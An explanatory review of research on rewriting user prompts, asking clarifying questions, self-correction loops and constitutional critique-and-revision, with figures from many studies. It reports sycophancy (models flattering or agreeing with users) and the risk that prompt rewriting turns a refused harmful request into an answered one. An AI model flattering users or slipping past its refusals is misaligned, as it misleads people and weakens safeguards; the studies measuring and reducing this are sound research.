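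The choice of answering model clearly made a large difference. Llama-3-8B's rewrites won 36.5% of comparisons when it answered them itself and 58.9% when GPT-4o did. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's strength explains part of this. The quality of the rewrite mattered too. With GPT-4o answering, the win rate was 58.9% for Llama-3-8B's rewrites, 66.8% for the small Ministral-3B's, and 79.6% for GPT-4o's own. But these differences don't show that any of the rewrites worked better than the original prompt, because poor rewrites could be making GPT-4o's answers worse.

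A study of only failed conversations also can't measure the break rate, which is how often rewriting the prompt spoils an answer that would have been good, because its sample includes only cases where the original answer was bad.

Five annotators judged a sample of 100 conversations. All five were authors of the paper and knew which prompt was the rewrite when they rated intent. They rated 74% of the rewrites as strongly preserving what the user wanted and 21% as preserving it "somewhat", while 5% preserved it less well than that. The 26% that didn't strongly preserve intent are a concern for a deployer who rewrites every message. Rewrites that only tidied the structure or shortened the text usually kept the intent. Among software prompts, the rewrites that lost it were often meant to make the request more specific or state its goal.

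The annotators also found assumptions in 74 of the 100 rewrites and rated them "very" plausible in 65% of those cases. Plausibility had no clear relation to whether the new answer was better. In one case where the new answer was worse, the rewriter had assumed that the user had Excel 2016, a plausible assumption that may be wrong.

Rewrites did better in longer conversations, which provided more context. GPT-4o-mini's win rate was 68% in conversations of fewer than five turns and 81% in longer ones. This is consistent with the information limit above, but another possible explanation is that the original answers were worse in longer conversations.

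### When rewriting makes search worse

Many assistants rewrite a user's question before searching a document collection. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (Kotte, 2026) tested this with dense retrieval, which returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The rewriter, Ministral 8B, received only the query and an instruction to make it clearer and add relevant context. Kotte scored the results by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten.

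On 648 financial questions, rewriting lowered the score in all four retrieval setups, by 9.0% on average. Replacing the rewriter, Ministral, with GPT-4o-mini or removing the randomness from Ministral's output reduced the loss in one of those setups from 10.3% to about 8%. On 300 scientific claims, rewriting made no significant difference. On 50 questions about Covid-19, it raised the score by 5.1%, but this gain was no longer statistically significant once Kotte corrected for testing three datasets.

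The wording of the instruction affected how often rewriting worsened the results. Under the standard instruction, rewriting worsened them for 35.3% of the financial queries. A minimal version, which told the rewriter to keep all technical terms, names and numbers, reduced this to 23.6%. An aggressive version, which allowed it to add context and expand abbreviations, raised it to 42.4%.

Kotte argues that the harm came from replacing words that appeared in the relevant documents with words that didn't. In the Covid-19 collection, rewriting sometimes did the opposite. For example, changing "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19", the usual term in those documents, raised one query's score from 0.32 to 0.87. The examples are convincing, but the measurements only partly support the explanation. The share of query words found in the relevant documents fell by 0.014 under the standard instruction and by 0.025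 under the minimal one, yet the minimal one did less harm. Replacement words were on average 1,153 times as common as the words they replaced in the improved Covid-19 queries, against 2.7 times in the worsened ones, but a few extreme cases dominate these averages, and the medians are 2.5 and 2.0.

Kotte also trained a gate to predict which rewrites would do harm. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful rewrite as riskier than a harmless one, was 0.593, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At the chosen threshold it caught 86.5% of the harmful rewrites, but only 38.9% of those it flagged were harmful, barely above the 35.3% among all rewrites. These figures imply that it flagged nearly 80% of the queries. It avoided most of the damage by blocking most rewrites, and its score of 0.499 was no better than the 0.500 from never rewriting, even though it had an unfair advantage because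 one of its inputs depended on knowing the relevant documents beforehand.

A perfect gate would have reached only 0.530. For a collection with settled vocabulary, the sensible default is to search with the user's own words. Kotte's results don't cover vague or conversational queries, where rewriting helps more. In Handa and Azad's multi-turn tests, for example, restating the request recovered some or all of the lost score.

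### How a rewrite changes the request

Kotte's worst cases show how small the damaging change can be. In each of these, the score fell to zero:

| Original query | Rewritten query | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" | "How can I rollover stock into my Roth IRA?" | Replaced a technical term |
| "Tax: 1099 paper form" | "Form 1099-NEC tax filing instructions" | Narrowed the request to one type of form |
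| "How does 'taking over payments' work?" | "What is the process for 'taking over payments' in e-commerce platforms?" | Invented a context |

A chat model might handle some of these better than a search engine. But in American retirement accounts, a rollover and a transfer are different procedures, so a chat model could answer the rewritten question correctly and still mislead the person who asked the original. The rewritten version also assumes that it can be done, when the user was asking whether it can.

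The rewriter may also be out of its distribution, since it is a language model receiving the same unfamiliar message. If it misreads hastily written French, it passes on a fluent English question about something else, with no sign that anything went wrong. It can also mishandle unfamiliar instructions. When a prompt in Sarkar and colleagues' data began with "modify:", the rewriter sometimes carried out the modification instead of rewriting the request. Passing the original along with the rewrite at least gives the main model a chance to detect the difference.

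Detailed rules can prevent some of these errors. The rewriting prompt in *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) forbids broadening or narrowing the question, generalising away concrete details, or answering it. The rewriter must also keep details implied by the "original question or answer", but in live use there is no answer yet. *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Bootstrapping LLMs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) filters rewrites by their textual similarity to the original. That would catch large changes but could easily miss the switch from "1099" to "1099-NEC".

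Another approach is to choose the type of rewrite for each query. *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) does this with a bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which option suits each case. Some fixed rewriting prompts led to more invented facts than no rewriting. The follow-up, *No One Size Fits All* (2026), reports that the best bandits reduced these errors up to twice as much as any fixed prompt across 13 question-answering benchmarks. A bandit needs a score for each answer while it learns, but few deployers can check every answer for invented facts.

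The 2025 paper found that expanding a specialist question before answering it worked much better than simplifying it. Kotte found that freely expanding specialist queries did the most harm, but that result is about finding documents, so the two are compatible. An assistant could search with the original words and give the expanded version only to the model that writes the answer.

### Rewriting for safer answers

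Rewriting can also target a specific bad behaviour. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters and turned each into statements of varying confidence, such as "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta" or the same claim introduced by "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all the questions and statements, and two model judges scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

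Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements scored higher by about 24% of the scale. The more certain the user sounded, the higher the score. The team then compared three remedies. The estimates below come from its statistical model, and lower means less sycophantic:

| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The same model turns it into a question, then answers | 0.16 |
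| A separate model turns it into a question and passes on only that | −0.55 |

Passing on only the question probably works best because it removes the user's opinion, so the answering model has nothing to agree with. But sometimes the opinion matters. If someone writes "I'm convinced this chest pain is just heartburn", a good answer addresses that conviction, and a neutral question about the causes of chest pain leaves it out. The study's topics had no clear right answers, so its results can't show whether the advice became more accurate. They do give fairly good evidence that rewriting can still change how recent chat models behave, even where it adds little to their accuracy.

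Zhou and colleagues found that models sometimes refuse a harmful request in one wording and comply with it in another, so a rewriter could accidentally turn a request the model would refuse into one it would answer. Sarkar and colleagues warn that this could happen, but they saw no case of it. They did see the opposite error, in which the rewriter turned an explicit writing request into an acceptable one that the user hadn't made. A deployer should therefore run its safety checks on the original message as well as the rewrite.

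### Asking the user instead

When a request is missing something important, the assistant can ask for it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to omit what seems obvious to them, and that this can leave the assistant with several reasonable readings. A passenger with only one trip in mind won't think to say which flight she means, even if the airline has cancelled two of her bookings.

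Whether to ask depends on the cost of a wrong guess. Let p be the chance that the rewriter guesses correctly, L the cost to the user of a wrong guess, and c the cost of answering a question. If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking is better when

(1 − p)L > c.

If a wrong guess is ten times as bad as asking a question, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 10%. This chance is hard to estimate because the model may not detect that the prompt has a second reading. Sarkar and colleagues recommend asking follow-up questions early in a conversation, when there is little context to guess from.

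A system has options between asking about a vague request and guessing silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research agents, sorts their responses to vague requests into asking a question, stating an assumption and going ahead, or showing no sign of having noticed the gap. Silent rewriting can push a system towards the last of these, because once the rewriter picks one reading, the main model has no reason to ask about a question that looks complete. The prompt in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has the model list up to five interpretations and answer each. This works well when the answers are short. The airline's assistant could give the compensation for a flight under 1,500 kilometres and for a longer one, and let the passenger pick the one that applies.

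Stating the assumption takes even less effort. A reply that begins "I'm assuming you mean yesterday's flight from Lyon to Rome" lets the passenger correct a wrong guess in the next message. If the assistant can issue refunds or cancel bookings, a correction may come too late, so the assistant should ask before acting.

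## Asking the model to check and revise its own answer

A deployer can have the model review its own draft and write a new one. This method, called intrinsic self-correction, needs no documents, tests or human reviewers, so it is easy to add to a product, but it can make good answers worse as well as fix bad ones.

### The review loop

The usual loop has three steps. For example, a passenger might ask about her cancelled flight from Lyon to Rome, which entitles her to €250 under the airline's rules.

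1. Answer. The model drafts a reply: "You are entitled to €400."
2. Review. The airline's software sends the draft back with an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer."
3. Revise. A last instruction asks for a new version: "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer."

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested both of these instructions. The loop can run again on the revised answer, and each round adds two model calls. Some versions merge the review and revision into one call. Others have the model output KEEP or CHANGE, and the software replaces the draft only after a CHANGE.

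### When a second pass raises accuracy

With a as the initial accuracy, f as the fix rate and b as the break rate, accuracy after the loop is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

Asking a model to check and revise its answers raises accuracy only if the revision fixes more wrong answers than it breaks right ones. This requires (1 − a)f > ab, where a is the initial accuracy, f is the fraction of wrong answers fixed, and b is the fraction of right answers broken. Suppose revision fixes 30% of wrong answers. If the model starts at 60% accuracy, revision helps as long as it breaks fewer than 20% of the right answers. If the model starts at 95.5%, revision must break fewer than about 1.4% of them to help.

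Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted fixes and breaks for 29 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The tests were GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Five of the results show how much depends on the starting accuracy:

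| Model and test | Right at first | Fix rate | Break rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 |

The two Llama models corrected wrong answers at the same rate. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, yet it gained 25.5 points because so few of its first answers were right. Its starting score is suspiciously low for grade-school arithmetic. Many of its first answers may have been cut off or in a format the scoring program couldn't read, in which case the second pass mostly repaired the output rather than the reasoning.

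Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. A deployer therefore can't assume that revision will raise or lower accuracy without measuring it.

An unchanged score can mean that revision used extra compute without affecting which answers were right. With the KEEP or CHANGE rule, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, and no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model output KEEP in 869 cases, and the software applied KEEP by default in 432 more.

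### GPT-4 in 2023

Huang and colleagues tested whether the gains claimed in earlier papers would remain without access to the correct answers. They used GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday facts) and HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several articles). GPT-3.5 answered every question in the evaluation sets, while GPT-4 answered a random sample of 200 questions from each set, or 100 for HotpotQA. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

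| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Loop stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

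In the last column, the software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revisions once they matched. This makes the break rate zero, because the model never revises a right answer. Two earlier papers had reported their gains this way. A live assistant has no answer key, so it can't use this stopping rule.

Some of the gains in that column hardly require the model to review its answer. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If the software reveals that the first choice was wrong, and the model then guesses at random among the options it hasn't tried, it has a 50% chance of finding the right one within two more tries. Guessing this way would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, not far below the 89.7% that Huang and colleagues measured.

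The paper gives totals for GPT-4 but not separate counts of fixes and breaks. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) works out the range in which those counts must fall. GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183, so it broke eight more answers than it fixed. Because it had only nine wrong answers to fix, it must have broken between 8 and 17 right ones, a break rate of 4.2% to 8.9%. Even if the loop had fixed all nine errors, a break rate of 4.8% would have cancelled the gain. In the run with the answer key, GPT-4 fixed four errors.

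### Two controls: voting and a better first prompt

A loop of checking and revising uses several model calls, so a fair comparison gives the alternative the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer. Three copies scored 83.2% after one round of debate, which produced six answers in total, while a majority vote over six independent answers scored 85.3%. After two rounds and nine answers, debate scored 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a vote over nine independent answers. Debate improved on a single answer, but mainly because it produced more answers to choose from.

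The other control is to state the full task in the first prompt. To test their Self-Refine method, Madaan and colleagues (2023) had a model write text from 20 to 30 given concepts, identify any it had missed, and add them. Coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0%, but the first prompt hadn't clearly told the model to use every concept. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt. Running the correction loop on those drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

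If a review prompt contains a requirement that the first prompt left out, the deployer should move it into the first prompt before trying a loop. For the airline, the requirement might be to quote the exact amount from the compensation rules. If a loop still improves the answers after this change, the review step itself is correcting some errors.

### Neutral wording and zero temperature

The instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed this wording for much of the damage. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass is in a field. When told to find problems, it responds that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest". It keeps "field" when asked instead to verify whether the response gives the most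 appropriate answer.

They also set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, to zero. Their argument is that a random choice can flip a verdict, especially if the model gives its verdict before its reasons, as GPT-3.5 tended to. GPT-4 usually reasoned first, and higher temperatures did it little harm. These are the average accuracies over up to six benchmarks, in per cent:

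| Model | Before revision | "Find problems" prompts | "Correct or incorrect" prompts | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

There is strong evidence that the prompt's wording matters. Temperature is a weaker explanation for the original result, because Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature and both still got worse. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5%, but only to 58.0% after one round with a milder prompt that asked it to verify the answer and explain.

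The gains from neutral prompts are less impressive, averaging between 0.6 and 1.1 points. They are also uneven. GPT-3.5 gained 16 points on HotpotQA, but only 0.3 on GSM8K and 0.1 on CommonSenseQA. Liu and colleagues give no error bars and no comparison with voting. Huang and colleagues gained almost six points on GSM8K by voting over three GPT-3.5 answers, which uses about as much compute as one round of review.

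One of their comparisons suggests that the benefit may come from explaining the reasoning rather than from the review itself. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA without an instruction to explain its reasoning. A review that put the reasons before the verdict raised this to 75.92%. The model got the same score on its first attempt when it had to explain its reasoning from the start.

Zhang's 2026 results also count against the claim that neutral wording makes self-correction work everywhere. In a test of five review instructions on 11 models, all five lowered average accuracy on BoolQ. The neutral instruction did the least harm. The more forcefully an instruction urged a change, the more the changes from right to wrong answers outnumbered those from wrong to right.

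### What happens after many rounds

If one round helps, it is tempting to run ten. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived what should happen if the fix and break rates stay the same from round to round. The accuracy aₜ after round t depends only on the accuracy before it:

aₜ = aₜ₋₁(1 − b) + (1 − aₜ₋₁)f.

The process settles where fixes and breaks cancel out, at

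a* = f/(f + b).

Each round multiplies the distance from a* by 1 − f − b. With f = 30% and b = 10%, this factor is 0.6 and a* is 75%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 66%, 69.6% and then 71.8% over three rounds. A model that starts at 95% falls to 87% and then 82.2%, approaching the same 75%.

Yang and colleagues call a* an upper bound, but it bounds accuracy only for a model that starts below it. The gain condition is equivalent to a < f/(f + b), so a loop that lowers accuracy in the first round will keep lowering it in later rounds.

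The formula, applied to Huang and colleagues' GPT-4 scores of 95.5%, 91.5% and 89.0%, gives a fix rate of about 32%, a break rate of about 6% and an eventual accuracy near 85%. These estimates are rough because there were only nine initial errors, but they fall within Reitich's limits.

The team estimated the rates from one round and used them to predict the next four. The predictions closely matched the results on eight models and eight benchmarks. In their procedure the model sees only its latest answer, but a chat assistant usually sees the whole conversation, including earlier reviews, and that may change the rates.

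Constant rates also don't account for some questions being harder than others. If an outside check prevents all breaks, b is zero and the formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%. But accuracy can't reach 100% if the model has no chance of answering some of the questions. In practice, the fix rate should fall because the easy errors get fixed first, leaving harder ones.

### Errors in the model's own text

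A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't apply what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these two causes by putting the same error in different places. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the test software inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply, then has the model continue from there. The tests range from trivial questions like this one to multi-step mathematics.

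The blind spot measures the gap between the conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text)/(accuracy with the error in the user's text).

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when the error it must correct is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's and 20% when it is its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning. These models corrected many of the same errors in a user's message, so they must often have had the knowledge they needed.

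Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Tsui suspects the training data is the cause. In most of the ordinary instruction-tuning collections he examined, the typical example contains no such word, so the models are rarely trained on answers that change course partway through.

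Adding "Wait" may improve a deployed assistant much less than it improved results on the benchmark. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the tests measure how often the word leads a model to fix a wrong answer, but not how often it leads one to abandon a right answer. Using it also requires the software to write into the model's reply, which many commercial models don't allow.

The size of the blind spot also depends on the test design. An inserted error may look like a finished answer, after which the model stops, whereas a user's message always requires a response. Tsui acknowledges that his tests can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from that of where it appears in the conversation. When errors that models had made and left uncorrected appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have known enough to catch more, but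 these rates suggest that real mistakes are much harder to spot than planted ones.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the middle of longer solutions. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of its reasoning, another model altered a step (changing 1.5 to 15, for example), and the first model carried on as if the text were all its own. In a variant, the opening came from a different model. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent:

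| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| QwQ 32B | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

Silver and colleagues emphasise that every model recovered at least sometimes without being prompted to review. But Llama 3.3, a strong model for its time, failed on more than half the problems after one altered step, and only R1 came close to its normal score.

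### Models that check themselves while reasoning

R1 and QwQ are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before the answer and often revise it on the way, so part of the review now happens while the model produces its first answer. Tsui found little or no blind spot in such models, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the same errors from another source.

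Most of the useful correction seems to happen before a reasoning model reaches its first complete answer, which leaves less for a separate review to do. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that eight reasoning models spent between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens on further checking after that answer, which raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. They also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that R1's checks after its first answer corrected just five failed answers, all by repairing the format. R1's good recovery from planted errors doesn't contradict these findings.

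Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, added an explicit review to five recent models. One of their tests was SAT, in which a model must set a list of variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only means going through the formula. The others included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which asks for expert knowledge. Fix and break rates below follow from the shares of changed answers that they report:

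| Model and test | Before | After | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH with open answers | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

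Checking and revising works very well on SAT, where the model can check its draft with confidence. On HLE, it looks more like guessing again. Haiku abandoned about three-quarters of its right answers there, but its score still rose because it had so few to lose. With five options per question, discarding every first answer and picking another at random would have raised its score from 11% to about 22%.

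Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it is to verify an answer in each BBEH task. The loop helped more on tasks rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). They reported no comparison with voting that used the same amount of compute, so some of the smaller gains may come merely from the extra attempt. The loop clearly failed in one of their word games, Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

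When Stav and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to review its reasoning, it improved slightly or held steady on every kind of task they tested. These results overturn the broad reading of the 2023 paper, that asking a model to do this makes it worse. But the reasons behind the older result still apply. Prompts that push a model to change its answer still make its answers worse, and a model that is usually right still has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

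In Zhang's test of Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K, a second pass fixed 27 wrong answers and broke 31 correct ones. About half of the model's first attempts hit a 1,024-token limit before the reasoning had finished, so this isn't a clean test of a reasoning model. On Corr2Cause, where its first answers were much weaker, the same model fixed 213 answers and broke 49.

### Finding an error and repairing it

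A successful correction involves several separate tasks. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides it into detecting that something is wrong, locating the error and producing a right answer. If d is the share of wrong answers that the review flags, and r is the share of flagged wrong answers that the revision gets right, then

f = d × r.

If a model detects only 20% of its errors and can repair 80% of those it detects, it corrects 16% of its errors. Better repair could raise that to 20% at most, while better detection could raise it to 80%.

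Models are often worse at finding their mistakes than at correcting them. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models they tested couldn't reliably judge their own reasoning. Zhang cites work by Tyen and colleagues (2024) that separates finding a mistake from correcting one whose location is known, and describes finding it as a bottleneck. In the airline's case, "You are entitled to €400" doesn't look wrong. Someone who tells the model to check the amount for flights under 1,500 kilometres has already located the mistake for it.

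The decomposition paper also proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. Gemini 3 Pro's fix rate on open BBEH questions, the lowest of the five models tested, would fit this. But the low rate could also arise because a strong model answers the easy questions correctly the first time, so the ones it gets wrong are harder. Comparing models' fix rates on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

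A gate avoids some of the damage by deciding which answers to send for review. Predicting that an answer is wrong isn't enough, though, because the revision may leave it wrong. The gate has to predict whether the revision will help. Zhang trained gates on features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the expected format:

| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
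|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The first gate beat both fixed policies, and the second added little to the gain from revision. On Corr2Cause the gates did worse than revising everything, and the one for Qwen3-Coder lost the entire improvement. Zhang treats all these figures as exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every gate was tested on questions not used to tune it.

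### Tests, documents and separate verifiers

When a model reviews its own answer without outside feedback, it does more computation but gets no new evidence about the right answer. The extra computation can be enough for SAT problems, where the question contains everything needed to check a solution, but not when the model has misremembered a fact or never received the compensation rules.

An outside check can change both the fix rate and the break rate. Suppose the software revises only the answers that the check flags. As before, the check flags a share d of the wrong answers, and revision repairs a share r of those. Let u be the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, and k the share of those that revision spoils. Then

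f = d × r and b = u × k.

A model that is right 95% of the time might, when it revises flagged answers, correct half of the wrong ones and spoil half of the right ones. If the model reviews itself and flags 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, accuracy falls by 4 percentage points. If an outside check flags 90% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, accuracy rises by 1.3 percentage points, although the model is no better at revising.

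Program tests are the clearest example. They show whether a program fails, and the error message often shows where. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Chen and colleagues (2023) in which models wrote significantly better code after seeing the results of running it. Tests can also protect code that already works. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that had passed their tests, without showing it the test results. It broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from another model, Mistral, it broke 100. Software that ran the tests first and revised only failing programs would have left all 357 unchanged. However, a faulty program that passed the tests would also go unrevised.

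Retrieved documents do the same job for facts. Huang and colleagues also cite Gou and colleagues (2023), whose models verified and corrected answers more effectively with search engines and calculators. Similarly, Zhang and Zhu's retrieved cases helped models judge whether an agent's actions were safe. For the airline, the check could simply fetch the rule for the route and compare its amount with the draft's. If the search returns an outdated rule, though, the loop will replace a correct amount with a wrong one.

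Reitich measured how much the quality of outside information matters by giving one model another's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems:

| Solutions supplied | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2's, to Mistral | 34.6% | 85.2% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 |
| Mistral's, to Llama 3.2 | 83.8% | 67.4% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 |

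Mistral's solutions were usually wrong, and Llama often followed them, so checking an answer against a weaker model's solution can make the answer worse.

A separate model can also choose between answers without rewriting them. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 wrote two answers to each GSM8K problem and Qwen 2.5 picked one. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.0%, with a fix rate of about 12% and a break rate under 2%.

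Some of that caution may come from a preference for the first answer listed. In a smaller test with four answers per problem, Qwen picked the first answer 79% of the time when Llama's original answer came first. After Reitich shuffled the order, Qwen still picked the first answer 67.5% of the time, and the break rate rose from 1.7% to 8.4%. Deployers should therefore vary the order of the candidates when testing a model as a verifier.

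### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks. Huang, Liu, Yang, Zhang, Stav and their colleagues didn't compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so models may have trained on problems much like those in it. Tsui planted artificial errors but used standard questions.

Silver and colleagues came closer to testing shifted inputs. QwQ recovered from a planted error in 66.4% of cases when it continued its own reasoning, but in only 24.0% when it continued reasoning that another model had started. They interpret this to mean that QwQ starts checking itself only if the text so far resembles its usual style. This could matter to a deployer who switches models mid-conversation. R1's recovery rate fell hardly at all, so not all reasoning models share this weakness.

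They also tested the models on GSM-Symbolic, which changes details of GSM8K problems while keeping their structure. When its own opening contained an error, R1 solved 80% of the altered problems and 90% of the matching originals. None of the other six models lost more than one percentage point, so R1's drop may be due to chance.

Reitich tested a different kind of shift, in which the problems stay the same but their proportions change. Reitich used Llama's solutions to help Mistral, and estimated one fix rate and one break rate from arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. These rates predicted accuracy on a new sample with the same mixture to within 0.8 points on average. For samples from a single level, the average error was 7.1 points. Estimating the rates separately for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

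None of these experiments shows whether self-correction repairs the failures that unfamiliar user messages cause. Under the gain condition, it could either raise or lower accuracy on those messages. Suppose the airline's assistant is right on 95% of clear English questions and 70% of misspelt French ones, and the loop fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. The loop would lower accuracy by 3.3 points in English and raise it by 5.5 in French, because more of the French answers are wrong to begin with.

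But the reviewer is the same model reading the same misspelt French. If it misunderstands the question again, the fix rate may drop to 10% and the break rate rise to 10%, and the loop would lower accuracy by 4 points in French as well. The airline can only find out which case applies by counting fixes and breaks on the French messages.

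## Critique and revision against written principles

A model that reviews its own draft with no outside information often misses its mistakes. In critique and revision, the model compares the draft with a constitution, which is a set of written principles. A deployer can use these principles to ask for almost any kind of behaviour without training a model.

### From training data to live answers

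*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, used critique and revision to make training data. The team gave a model trained only to be helpful 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a hacking app. The software then prompts the model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and the model writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. When prompted to rewrite the answer, the model advises against the hacking.

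The team generated four successive revisions for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the results. In a second stage, a model chose the better of two answers according to a principle, and reinforcement learning used those choices as its reward. The finished model answered directly, without the revision loop, so each answer took no extra computation.

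Some of Bai and colleagues' 2022 results are relevant to later systems, which run the critique and revision loop while the user waits. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. They also scored the answers with preference models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Each revision raised the harmlessness score and lowered the helpfulness score.

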